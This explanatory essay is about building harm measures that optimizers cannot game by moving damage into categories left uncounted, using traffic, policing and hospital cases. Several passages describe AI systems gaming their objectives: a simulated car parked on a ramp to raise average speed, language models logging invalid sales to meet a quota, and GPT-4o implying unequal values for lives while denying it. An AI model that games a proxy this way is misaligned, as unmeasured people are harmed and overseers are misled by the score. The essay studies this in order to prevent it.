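# Designing harm measures for AI systems that resist shifting damage into uncounted severities

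## What a harm measure is

A harm measure is a rule that turns the injuries, deaths and other damage in an outcome into a number, a ranking or a verdict. A yearly count of road deaths is one of the simplest. US transport agencies use another when they calculate dollar totals to weigh a new safety regulation. A legal ban on a weapon is also a harm measure, but it gives only a verdict, lawful or unlawful. People need harm measures because nobody can tell which of two casualty lists with thousands of entries is worse just by looking at them.

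A measure that describes past harm fairly well can still fail when someone uses it to make decisions. Suppose a city tells a computer system to reduce traffic deaths, and the easiest way to do so leaves more people maimed. If the measure does not count maiming, the score improves anyway. Harm shifting means improving the score by moving damage to where the measure does not count it or gives it too little weight. The aim is to design a measure whose score does not improve when harm is shifted.

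### Headline metrics and severity categories

Large efforts to reduce harm tend to be judged by a single headline metric. Target 3.6 of the United Nations' development goals was to halve global deaths and injuries from road accidents by 2020. The World Health Organization's *SDG indicator metadata* (2021) defines the official indicator as road deaths per 100,000 people, which leaves out injuries. This omission has a practical excuse, since only about 70 countries regularly send the organization high-quality data even on causes of death, and injuries are presumably harder to count. Still, a country that halved its road deaths while its crippling injuries doubled would look like a success on this indicator.

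The two counts can move in opposite directions. In 2025, 1,538 people died on Britain's roads, 4% fewer than the year before, but the number killed or seriously injured rose by 4% to 29,918, according to final figures summarised by TRL (2026), a transport research body. That is about 20 more serious injuries for each death fewer, give or take a few for rounding. Whether 2025 was a better or a worse year therefore depends on which count is used as the headline figure. There is no sign in these figures that anyone traded one for the other, and the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, provisional results* (2026) describes a decade in which both counts fell, the combined one more slowly.

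"Seriously injured" is a severity category, meaning a class of harm that a measure treats as one kind, and it covers a wide range of injuries. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2025) breaks down the 2024 injuries for police forces that record them from a fixed list. These figures exclude London's Metropolitan Police. The worst recorded injury was the loss of all or part of an arm or leg for 80 people, and a broken arm, collarbone or hand for 3,089. Both groups count as seriously injured. A finer scale divides the category into three levels and rates a lost limb as "moderately serious", the middle level, and a broken hand one level lower. On the coarse scale, replacing 80 broken hands with 80 lost legs would not change the total number of serious injuries.

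### Optimizers, proxies and specification gaming

An optimizer is any person, institution or AI system that searches for the option scoring best on a given measure. It need not be generally intelligent. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) retells the case of a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing trash to its handler. The dolphin began hiding trash in a corner of its habitat and tearing off small pieces, earning one fish per piece. The number of pieces was a proxy, which is the objective given to an optimizer in place of everything its designers care about. For AI systems, Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification (everything the designers want), the design specification (the proxy written into the system) and the revealed specification (how the system behaves).

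Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is AI researchers' term for an optimizer satisfying the letter of its objective but not its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a case in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. Institutions also game their measures. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of performance targets in English health care, cites a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. Many practices met it by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead.

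Harm shifting is specification gaming in which exploiting the loophole causes somebody else injury or loss. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a small and fairly benign example. On a simulated highway with a merging ramp, an AI trained by trial and error drove some of the cars and a model of human driving drove the rest. The AI was rewarded for high average speed as a proxy for the true goal, short commutes. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their car on the ramp and leave it there. Most of the traffic was on the main road and no longer had to brake, so average speed went up. Average commute time also went up, because the people on the ramp never arrived. A stopped car lowers the average speed by a limited amount, but its passengers' delay grows for as long as it stays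 there.

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings. Optimizing the proxy lowered the true score in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop came suddenly, once the system passed some threshold of capability. The proxy and the true score were strongly correlated in most cases, so checking the proxy against past behaviour would have given a designer little warning.

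These were small, purpose-built systems, but general language models behave similarly. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested leading models in eight settings, each with a loophole. In one, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can meet its quota only by logging invalid sales, such as a colleague's. Every leading model they tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most settings. They also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after training in step-by-step reasoning, and found that the training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Explicitly telling a model not to use the loophole considerably reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

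*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from September 2026, found mixed evidence on whether more capable models reward hack more often. The evidence was consistent that they find more elaborate exploits and that no known remedy holds up reliably as capability grows. Sophistication is probably more worrying than frequency for the design of harm measures, because a crude optimizer may never discover that it can lower the death count by raising some injury nobody listed.

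### Two traffic plans

An invented example makes the question exact. A city's traffic-control system must choose between two plans for the coming year.

| | Deaths | People who lose a leg |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 20 | 100 |
| Plan B | 10 | 300 |

Every victim has 40 years of life left. All else is equal, including cost and travel time. A measure that counts only deaths ranks Plan B first because it results in 10 deaths rather than 20.

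Moving from plan A to plan B prevents 10 deaths and adds 200 lost legs. People who agree on every fact in the table can still disagree about whether this is harm shifting. One person may see a hard but fair trade, since most people would sooner lose a leg than die. Another may object that the city improved its headline figure by adding 200 amputations that the figure leaves out. They disagree about the exchange rate, which is how many cases of one harm are as bad as one case of another. Plan B adds 20 lost legs for each death it prevents, so B is the better plan if one death is worse than 20 lost legs, and A is better if one death is less bad than that.

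The same point in symbols will be useful. A weight is the number by which a measure multiplies each case in a severity category. Give a death the weight 1 and a lost leg the weight *w*. The total harm is then

- Plan A: 20 + 100*w*
- Plan B: 10 + 300*w*

Plan B has the lower total when 200*w* is less than 10, that is, when *w* is below 0.05. The exchange rate is 1/*w*, so a weight of 0.05 again gives 20 legs per death.

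Counting only deaths amounts to setting *w* to zero. No number of lost legs then counts as much as one death, so the measure would rank a plan with 19 deaths and 100,000 lost legs above Plan A. Even someone who thinks B is the right choice therefore has no reason to trust a rule that would rank B above A however many people lost a leg.

Governments have had to put numbers on how bad an injury is compared with a death. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Treatment of the Values of Life and Injury in Economic Analysis* values injuries as fractions of a death. It sorts them by the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which grades a single injury from 1 to 6. Its sample injuries include the amputation of a toe at grade 2, the amputation of a foot at grade 3 and a crushed leg at grade 4. It does not list the loss of a whole leg, which would most naturally fall at grade 3 or 4. For Britain, Transport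 Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* lists the cost of a death as £2,411,659 and the cost of a serious injury as £271,003.

| Source of the weight | Weight of a lost leg | Lost legs per death | Plan A total | Plan B total | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 0 | no limit | 20 | 10 | B |
| FAA, grade 2 | 0.047 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 24.1 | B |
| Break-even | 0.05 | 20 | 25 | 25 | tie |
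| FAA, grade 3 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 30.5 | 41.5 | A |
| Transport Scotland, serious injury | 0.112 | 8.9 | 31.2 | 43.7 | A |
| FAA, grade 4 | 0.266 | 3.8 | 46.6 | 89.8 | A |

On either country's official rates, Plan A is better by a wide margin, and the deaths-only verdict looks like harm shifting. The British rate probably understates the case for Plan A, since it averages over a category in which broken bones far outnumber lost limbs. The amount of money assigned to a death does not affect the ranking. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) has raised that amount from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, but the injury values are fixed fractions of it and rise in proportion.

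None of this proves that A is the better plan. The American rates are based on what people would pay for small reductions in risk, and someone may reasonably think that is a poor guide to how bad it is to die. Health statisticians weigh the same injury differently, using disability weights. The official rates do show that the answer depends on how much an injury counts relative to a death, and that the deaths-only measure sets this weight at zero, an extreme value that few people would defend if they saw it written down.

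Anyone who chooses consistently between mixed harms is applying some exchange rate between them, even if they never write it down. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates such rates for a language model by having it choose among many outcomes, fitting a curve for how much it values different quantities of each good, and calculating how much of one good is worth as much to it as a given amount of another. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied a much lower value for lives in the United States than for lives in China, and a lower value for lives in China than for lives in Pakistan. The same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

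### Three tests for a measure

A good score cannot show that a measure is working. Bevan and Hood make this point about managers who see only that a hospital has met its target. The hospital may be doing well, but it may also have let unmeasured services decline, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or altered the data. The reported figure looks the same in every case. The measure itself therefore needs to be checked before an optimizer uses it, and three tests cover most of what to check.

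**Does it cover the harm?** The deaths-only measure fails this test because it doesn't count lost legs. A measure can also miss harm in some places. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Other measures are too vague to test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument by Google DeepMind that one of its models could not cause severe harm by covertly working against its developers. The reviewers found no formal definition of severe harm and no classification of harm types. In the car industry, they would have expected an injury severity scale.

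**Does it weight the harm correctly?** A measure can list every injury and still weight some of them wrongly. If the city added lost legs to its measure at a weight of 0.01, the measure would pass the first test, but the system would still choose Plan B even if the true weight were above 0.05. There are mathematical results on how much a missing category or a wrong weight can distort an optimizer's choices. The two faults have somewhat different effects, which is one reason to test for them separately.

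**Can anyone manipulate its inputs?** The total depends on how someone decides which injuries are "serious". The Welsh Government notes that when English police forces stopped relying on officers' judgement and began to derive severity from a fixed list of injuries, the share of casualties recorded as serious went up. The reform was honest and probably improved the records, but it raised the figure without any change on the roads. A less honest change could lower it. In the traffic example, a clerk could switch the American verdict from Plan A to Plan B by recording lost legs as grade 2 instead of grade 3.

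An AI system can affect its inputs more directly than a clerk can, because it acts on the world that supplies them. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system meant to satisfy its users' preferences about where to go. It could raise its score by giving good directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach.

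## Five ways damage leaves a count

Harm shifting can take five forms. Substitution replaces a harm that counts heavily with one that counts lightly or not at all. Reclassification records the same injury in a lower category. Deferral delays harm until after the counting period ends. Displacement moves harm onto people who aren't counted. Selection turns away the cases most likely to go badly, so they never enter the figures.

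| Mechanism | How the city's traffic system could do it | What permits it | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Choose Plan B, with 10 fewer deaths and 200 more lost legs | A missing category, or one with too low a weight | A defensible weight for every category |
| Reclassification | Log a lost leg as grade 2 instead of grade 3 | A sharp drop in weight at a line drawn by the party under judgement | Independent coding and smaller steps between categories |
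| Deferral | Put off road repairs, so that the extra crashes come next year | A cut-off date | Longer follow-up, with a weight that tapers off |
| Displacement | Send heavy lorries through the next town | A boundary around the people or places that count | Counting everyone the decision affects |
| Selection | Hand the most dangerous junctions back to manual control | A total that covers only the cases the optimizer accepts | Counting everyone who needed the service |

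### Proxy failure

All of this can happen without anyone cheating. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) describes a general pattern, found in colonial governments, brains and peahens, in which a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for it. In Hanoi in 1902, the goal was fewer rats, and French officials paid residents first for rat corpses and later for tails. People began cutting off the tails and letting the rats go, and some farmed rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged.

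John and colleagues argue that a pressure towards this kind of failure arises whenever the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are many ways to raise it without serving the goal. Agents then look for the easiest way to raise the proxy, which often seems to be one that does nothing for the goal. Blind trial and error also finds such ways, but more slowly. John and colleagues also suggest that more complex systems are more prone to failure, though they concede that this still needs rigorous testing.

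Regulators can rarely do without proxies. They often cannot observe the goal directly or foresee every consequence of an action, and they have to rank their options on a single scale to choose consistently. But pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail. Agents usually want other things besides a good score, and a regulator that is itself under pressure has a reason to correct the proxy. A firm, for example, will go bankrupt if its internal targets drift too far from profit. Public bodies may face less of this pressure.

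A shift in harm therefore does not prove gaming, which here means that someone acted with the figure in mind. Statistics can show that harm moved, but they seldom show why.

### Substitution: red-light cameras

Red-light cameras photograph drivers who enter a junction after the light has turned red. They are meant to prevent right-angle crashes, in which one car hits the side of another. But a driver who fears a fine may brake hard and be hit from behind. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) examined 132 camera sites in seven US jurisdictions. The researchers estimated how many crashes each site would have had without a camera and compared this with the actual number.

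| | Expected without cameras | Observed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angle crashes | 1,542 | 1,163 | −379 |
| Rear-end crashes | 2,521 | 2,896 | +375 |
| Right-angle crashes with definite injury | 351 | 296 | −55 |
| Rear-end crashes with definite injury | 131 | 163 | +32 |

The total for the two kinds of crash barely changed, so whether the cameras helped depends almost entirely on how bad each kind is. Right-angle crashes are much more likely to hurt someone. About 23% of those expected without cameras involved a definite injury, against 5% of rear-end crashes. With cameras, there were 55 fewer right-angle injury crashes and 32 more rear-end ones, so on injury crashes alone the cameras come out ahead unless a rear-end crash is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a right-angle one. The study estimated the average cost at $53,659 for a rear-end injury crash and $64,468 for a right-angle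 one, a ratio of 0.83. Across all crashes, it found a net saving of $14.4 million, or about $39,000 per site per year. Counting only right-angle crashes would have put the saving at $18.5 million.

The costing also revealed a fault in the severity categories. In rear-end crashes, injuries that police at the scene had marked as "possible" cost more on average than those they had marked as evident. The likely reason is whiplash, which looks minor at the roadside and becomes expensive later. The "definite injury" rows above leave out these "possible" injuries. Because of the anomaly, the researchers gave all injury crashes of one type, including fatal ones, the same average cost. That hides any change in severity within a type, and right-angle crashes did seem to become slightly more severe in two of the seven jurisdictions. The researchers estimated that allowing for this could cut the saving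 by about $4 million.

Others doubt there was any saving. In *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks*, Gallagher and Fisher (2020) studied Houston after voters had the cameras removed in 2010. Morel (2020) summarises the result in *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras*: right-angle collisions rose by about 26%, all others fell by 19%, and overall safety was no different, even allowing for the severity of injuries. Gallagher and Fisher think earlier studies overstated the cameras' benefits because cities install them after a run of bad years, when crashes would have fallen anyway. That is a fair criticism of many studies, but the federal study used a method designed to correct for this. In *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, Cohn, Kakar and colleagues (2020) pooled results from 38 studies and found 24% fewer right-angle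 crashes, 19% more rear-end crashes and 20% fewer injury crashes overall. They rated only five of the 38 studies at low risk of bias.

There is good evidence that the substitution happens, but its net effect is disputed. It was also a side effect, because drivers who brake to avoid a fine aren't trying to improve crash statistics. Trades between deaths and injuries are harder to interpret than trades between types of crash, because some of the additional injured may be survivors who would otherwise have died. Sometimes trading deaths for injuries is the purpose, as with less-lethal weapons.

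### Reclassification: downgraded assaults

The FBI's rules for crime statistics divide assaults into aggravated and simple. An aggravated assault involves a dangerous weapon, a serious injury such as a broken bone, or an intent to cause one. Only aggravated assaults count toward the headline total of serious crimes, and the police force whose record is at stake classifies each case.

In 2014 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the city's police had recorded nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offences in a single year. The inspector general then checked 3,856 reports of lesser crimes from 2008 to 2014. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Review of Crime Classification Practices* (2015), about 9% of the simple assaults should have been recorded as aggravated assaults. Correct coding would have raised the annual count of aggravated assaults by an average of 36%.

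The newspaper suspected that carelessness alone didn't explain the errors. A reposted copy of its investigation, *LAPD Misclassified Nearly 1,200 Crimes* (2014), cites Eli Silverman of John Jay College, who argued that innocent mistakes should overstate a crime's seriousness about as often as they understate it. Nearly all the mistakes the reporters found had turned a serious crime into a minor one.

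Checking the direction of errors is useful, but equal numbers of upgrades and downgrades are the wrong baseline. The inspector general's figures imply that police recorded roughly four simple assaults for every aggravated one. A police audit found that about 6% of aggravated assaults in 2014 should have been recorded as simple. The error rate for simple assaults was similar, at 9%, but because there were so many more of them, the two rates produce about six times as many downgrades as upgrades. The inspector general blamed poor procedures, a widespread misunderstanding of the definition and unclear FBI guidance on cases such as choking, and attributed a small number of errors to individual officers' mistakes. That explanation fits the figures at least as well as deliberate downgrading does.

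The police department pointed out that errors would not distort the trend if the error rate stayed constant. But after the department retrained its staff, recorded aggravated assaults rose, and the inspector general attributed at least some of the 2015 rise to better coding. Anyone judging the department by its headline figure would have penalised it for becoming more accurate.

Washington, D.C. has had a similar dispute, with open accusations of deliberate manipulation. The House Oversight Committee's press release *Comer Demands All Records from Completed Internal Investigation into Manipulated D.C. Crime* repeats the Republican-led committee's finding that the then police chief pressed commanders to manipulate the statistics. It adds that an internal police inquiry substantiated claims involving members of the leadership. The House Oversight Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying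 the Trump Administration's Attacks* replies that a leaked draft of the federal prosecutors' own report contradicted the committee on misclassified assaults. The city's inspector general reviewed the data for 2015 to 2025 and found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of controls, but did not indicate any fraud or intent, Newsday (2026) reported. The inspector general traced classification errors to a 2013 decision to disband the independent unit that reviewed crime reports. Restoring some form of independent review would help whether or not the errors were honest. A smaller difference in weight between the categories would also help, because if a simple assault counted for half an aggravated one, each miscoded case would distort the total half as much.

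### Deferral: day 366

Evidence of intent is much stronger in a case from Newark, New Jersey. US regulators judged organ transplant programmes by the share of patients still alive one year after surgery, and a programme that fell too far below its expected rate could lose its Medicare funding. Newark Beth Israel Medical Center transplanted 38 hearts in 2018, and six of the recipients died within a year. Its survival rate was therefore 84.2%, compared with about 91.5% nationally. A seventh death would have lowered the hospital's rate to 81.6%.

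One of the 38, Darryl Young, never woke up after his operation. In 2019 ProPublica's *Audio Shows Hospital Kept Vegetative Patient on Life Support to Boost Survival* published recordings of staff meetings about him. The programme's director said the team needed to keep Young alive until at least June 30, the date of the next survival report. He also cautioned staff against offering the family palliative care before September, the anniversary of the transplant. In another recording a surgeon recalled an earlier lung patient who stayed in the hospital until day 366, went to a rehabilitation unit and died that day.

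The hospital replied that excerpts taken out of context may distort what was meant, and that staff had spoken with Young's family repeatedly. Federal inspectors found notes of a poor prognosis in the records of a patient whose details matched Young's, but no evidence that anyone had told the next of kin, according to ProPublica's *Federal Regulators Newark Beth Israel Put Patients in Immediate Jeopardy*. The director called the plan "very, very unethical, immoral but unfortunately very practical", arguing that a programme that has been shut down saves nobody. This is a clear case of gaming because he named the figure as his reason, though his argument is not absurd, since future patients might well have suffered if the programme had closed.

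Deaths within 30 days of an operation are a standard measure of surgical quality, so hospitals could improve their results by keeping patients alive just past the limit. Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample*, looked for a resulting jump in deaths on days 31 to 35 in 1,725,291 surgical admissions to 158 US hospitals. No hospital showed a statistically significant rise, and an earlier study of bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York found none either.

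This is less reassuring than it sounds. The paper describes comparing five daily death rates at each hospital with the next five, using a test based only on rank order. With so few values, the test cannot produce a p-value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) below a few thousandths. The researchers had tightened the significance threshold to 0.00029 because they were testing so many hospitals. If they ran the test as described, no hospital could have failed it, however many deaths it had postponed. The only remaining evidence is the survival curve for all the hospitals together, which shows no visible drop around day 30. This is evidence against widespread deferral, at least among deaths in hospital, which are the only ones in the data. The stakes may also have been lower than in Newark, where a single death could trigger an audit.

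In July 2022 the US transplant network changed its measure to whether a transplanted organ survives for 90 days and, if it does, whether it survives to one year (Malamon, Ho and colleagues, 2023, *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance metrics*). This separates early failures from later ones, but a death on day 366 is still not counted. Giving deaths a weight that declines gradually over several years would remove the reason to delay a death past any single date. It would not fix the other fault in the Newark figure, which counted a patient in a permanent vegetative state as a complete success.

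### Displacement: deaths after discharge

Displacement is hard to document cleanly. The nearest case comes from *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a review of what happens when hospitals' results are made public. One study it covers, by Baker and colleagues, found that after publication began, deaths in hospital fell for most conditions, while deaths soon after discharge rose. That pattern could appear if some patients who would once have died on the ward now died elsewhere. Hospitals may have sent very sick people home to protect their figures. They may equally have shortened stays to save money, which would have moved some deaths out of the wards without anyone considering the statistics.

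Counting deaths after discharge as well as in hospital removes the incentive and helps to show whether anyone was worse off. Baker and colleagues found that deaths within 30 days, wherever they happened, fell for heart failure and obstructive lung disease and rose for stroke. For the first two conditions, the increase after discharge did not cancel the improvement in hospital. The usual difficulty is getting the data, since a hospital knows who died on its wards but has to find out who died at home. *Building less-flawed metrics* lists convenience among the main causes of bad measures, because people collect data that are easy to get but only loosely related to what they need to know.

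The red-light camera study shows how to check for displacement between places, because its researchers also examined junctions without cameras. They found a modest fall in right-angle crashes there, the opposite of displacement, perhaps because drivers did not know which junctions had cameras. They put little confidence in this result because rear-end crashes had not risen there, as they had at junctions with cameras.

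### Selection: the patients surgeons turn away

In an invented example, a surgeon sees 100 patients. For 90 of them, an operation carries a 1% risk of death. The other 10 are much sicker, with a 20% risk if the surgeon operates and a 50% risk otherwise. Operating on everyone leads to 2.9 expected deaths and a published death rate of 2.9%. Turning away the 10 sickest lowers the published rate to 1% but raises expected deaths among all 100 patients from 2.9 to 5.9.

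There is some evidence that doctors respond this way. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* cites findings that, in US states that publish results, heart-attack patients whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood are less likely to have a blocked artery reopened. ProPublica reported that some transplant centres had turned down patients they considered too sick. In England, where cardiac surgeons have published results since 1994, *Professional autonomy and surveillance* raises the same possibility as a concern rather than a finding.

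A lower treatment rate among the sickest patients may reflect gaming, but publication may also have made doctors more careful about operations with little chance of success. Telling these apart requires outcomes for all the patients, including those who had no operation. The best-known study to examine this, by Dranove and colleagues, found that average mortality at hospitals performing bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania rose by 0.45 percentage points, on a base of 33%, after the two states began to publish report cards. That base is far too high for bypass operations alone, so the figure presumably covers a wider group of heart patients. But the review of public reporting describes the evidence as statistically marginal, and this was the only one of its 22 studies on mortality to find a plainly harmful effect. Twelve found that publication reduced deaths, seven found no significant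 effect and two had mixed results. Doctors probably do avoid some of the sickest patients, but publishing death rates may still save lives overall.

The usual remedy is to adjust each surgeon's rate for how sick the patients were. This weakens the motive for selection (refusing sick patients) but creates a motive for reclassification, because a surgeon's adjusted rate improves if the records make patients look sicker than they are. Qiu and colleagues cite reports of hospitals doing this. Counting deaths among everyone who needed treatment avoids the problem, though someone then has to decide who needed it.

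### What institutions can show about a stronger optimizer

These cases show that the loopholes are real. Experts designed most of the measures, and ordinary people found ways around them without much searching, sometimes by accident. A more capable system would presumably find at least as many loopholes in the same measure.

The cases are a poor guide to how much harm such a system would shift. People in institutions have other aims besides the score, and John and colleagues treat those aims as constraints on how far anyone pushes a proxy. In Newark, the hospital was absorbing the cost of Young's stay, at a time when intensive care typically cost more than $3,000 a day, and administrators kept asking the transplant team why he was still there. Eight current and former staff members talked to reporters despite fearing for their jobs. A traffic system whose only objective is the death count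 has no such constraints unless its designers add them. For the same reason, the lack of a visible jump in deaths after day 30 at American hospitals in 2010 and 2011 is very little evidence about software that can search millions of options. However, a city can test a traffic system in simulation before using it and log everything it does, which nobody can do with a surgeon.

Theoretical work suggests that making a system more capable can turn a useful proxy into a harmful one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within a mathematical model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless its designers have conveyed an astronomical amount of information about what they want. A suitable proxy that conveys much less information can still do good if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues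 that nobody can tell in advance where the harm begins, because that would require a full mathematical statement of the true goal. If that is right, a city that upgrades its traffic software needs to check its harm measure again, even if the old version never exploited it.

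## Harm compared with what

The number of amputees goes up by one when a surgeon amputates the crushed leg of a driver who would otherwise have died, and also when a pedestrian loses a healthy leg after being run over by a lorry. The driver is better off than they would have been, and the pedestrian is much worse off. A city that judged itself by the number of amputees could improve its score by letting drivers like this one die. A city whose policies were maiming people could also describe the extra amputees as survivors. Telling these cases apart requires a baseline, the state of affairs that an outcome is compared with.

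### Who are the extra amputees?

Plan B leaves 300 people without a leg, 200 more than Plan A does, and at least 180 of the 300 would have been unhurt under Plan A. Only 20 people die under Plan A, so the defence that Plan B saved its amputees from death can apply to at most 20 of them. At most another 100 would have lost a leg under either plan.

The totals do not fix the exact numbers, because they do not show which people each plan would hurt. These are the two extremes, with Plan A as the baseline:

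| | The plans mostly hurt the same people | The plans hurt entirely different people |
|---|---|---|
| Better off under Plan B | 10 | 120 |
| Worse off under Plan B | 190 | 310 |

In the left-hand column, ten people die under either plan, ten lose a leg instead of dying, 100 lose a leg either way, and 190 lose a leg who would have been unhurt. In the right-hand column, all 120 of Plan A's victims escape and 310 other people take their place. Nobody can observe which column is closer to the truth, because each person lives through only one plan. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) makes the same point about medicine, where even a perfect randomised trial only sets limits on how many patients a treatment made worse off.

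The survivor defence could work for a different plan. If a plan led to 10 deaths and 110 lost legs, all ten extra amputees might be people it had saved. A measure that counted only amputations would still rank it below Plan A. A weighted total of deaths and lost legs would avoid this error if a lost leg weighed less than a death, so a measure with sensible weights can account for rescues without a baseline. It needs a baseline if its designers think causing a new injury is worse than failing to prevent one.

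### Worse off than otherwise

The leading philosophical definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, says roughly that an event harms someone overall if it makes things go worse for them, on the whole, than they would otherwise have gone. On this account, the lorry harms the pedestrian, but the surgeon does not harm the driver.

The simple account has trouble with preemption, where one cause of harm acts before another can. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, so on the simple account the bombing did not harm them, which is hard to accept. A measure built this way would count no harm in killing anyone who was about to die anyway. Beckers and colleagues solve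 this with a method from the theory of causation. They keep some of what actually happened, in this case that the rebels killed nobody, and ask what would have happened without the bomb. The refugees would then have lived, so the bomb harmed them.

Another difficulty is that failing to help someone can look like harm. In a standard example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than he would otherwise have been, but Batman has not harmed him. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) lists such cases among the most serious challenges to the account. Beckers and colleagues respond by setting a default level of well-being and counting only outcomes below it as harm. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default is to go without. American waiters expect tips and depend on them, so a diner who leaves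 nothing harms the waiter, though the same diner in much of Europe might not. Similarly, if a city never builds a pedestrian crossing, whether it harmed the people hit there depends on whether they were entitled to expect one.

Whether an act counts as harm can therefore depend on the choice of default. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare a doctor who ignores guidelines and leaves a patient untreated with a passer-by who also does nothing. The patient dies in both cases. The doctor did harm because the natural default for a doctor is to treat the patient, while the passer-by, whose natural default is to do nothing, only failed to help. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever is asking the question, much as researchers choose the control group for a trial. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* argues that only some alternatives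 are relevant to judging an act. This narrows the choice, but someone must still decide which alternatives are relevant.

Philosophers have also proposed a historical baseline, which is usually understood to compare people with how they were before. *What it means for an event to harm* combines this baseline with a causal account of harming. A historical baseline would be harder to manipulate, since medical records can show that someone used to have two legs. But if "before" means before the crash, the rescued driver and the injured pedestrian have suffered the same harm, and the measure again does not distinguish rescue from injury.

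The philosopher Seana Shiffrin rejects comparison as the basis of harm and holds that some states are harms in themselves. Beckers and colleagues retell her example of a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her from a fast river. Shiffrin holds that the rescue harmed the woman, even though it saved her life. Beckers and colleagues think whether it harmed her depends on whether the rescuer could have avoided breaking the arm and, if so, on whether the default is a safe rescue or drowning. Richens and colleagues object to lists of bad states because people can suffer harm without ending up in one. For example, a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings harms the winner, though the winner is still rich.

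Shiffrin's view does fit one ordinary use of injury figures. Under Plan B, 300 people will need artificial legs, and a city can count them without guessing what would have happened to them under another plan. It makes sense to keep that count and to compare it with a baseline only when judging the decision.

### Two definitions and one disease

Richens and colleagues turned the comparative account into a formula. They take each person's well-being under the default action, subtract their well-being under the action chosen, and count the result as zero if it is negative. The average over everyone is the expected harm:

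harm = average of max(0, well-being under the default − actual well-being)

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. A risky drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The default is no treatment.

| Per 100 patients | Gentle drug | Risky drug |
|---|---|---|
| Die | 20 | 20 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
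| Die, but would have lived untreated (harm, Richens and colleagues) | 0 | 10 |
| Harm, Beckers and colleagues | 16 | 20 |

The risky drug kills 20 patients, and half of them would have recovered without it, assuming that a bad reaction to the drug is unrelated to the ability to fight off the disease. Both drugs save 30 lives on balance, so a measure that counts only deaths scores them equally. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the change in average well-being. A designer who prefers the gentle drug must therefore subtract an extra penalty for harm from average well-being. This penalty is the harm multiplied by a number λ, called harm aversion.

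They also call an action strictly harmful if some other action would do at least as much good on average with less harm. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any measure based only on the action and its outcome will give its best score to a strictly harmful action after some change in circumstances, even if the system retrains afterward. Their own rule never recommends a strictly harmful action. The theorem shows that a damaging change exists, but not that it is likely, and it relies on their definition of harm. Their rule also needs a causal model of how each person would have fared under the default, which outcome data alone cannot supply.

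Avoiding harm may sometimes require giving up little benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their rule to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. Compared with the dose that had the greatest average effect, a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect.

Beckers and colleagues say an action harms someone if the outcome falls below the default level of well-being and the action caused it instead of a better outcome that some alternative would have allowed. The amount of harm is the shortfall from the default or from that better outcome, whichever is smaller. A diner who has only $5 and leaves a $1 tip where $20 is customary has therefore done $4 worth of harm, not $19.

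In the two-drug example, the default is taken to be a cure. The risky drug then harms all 20 patients who die on it, including the ten whom the disease would have killed, because the drug killed them first. If the two drugs' effects are independent, the gentle drug harms 16 of the 20 who die on it, because those 16 would have survived on the risky drug.

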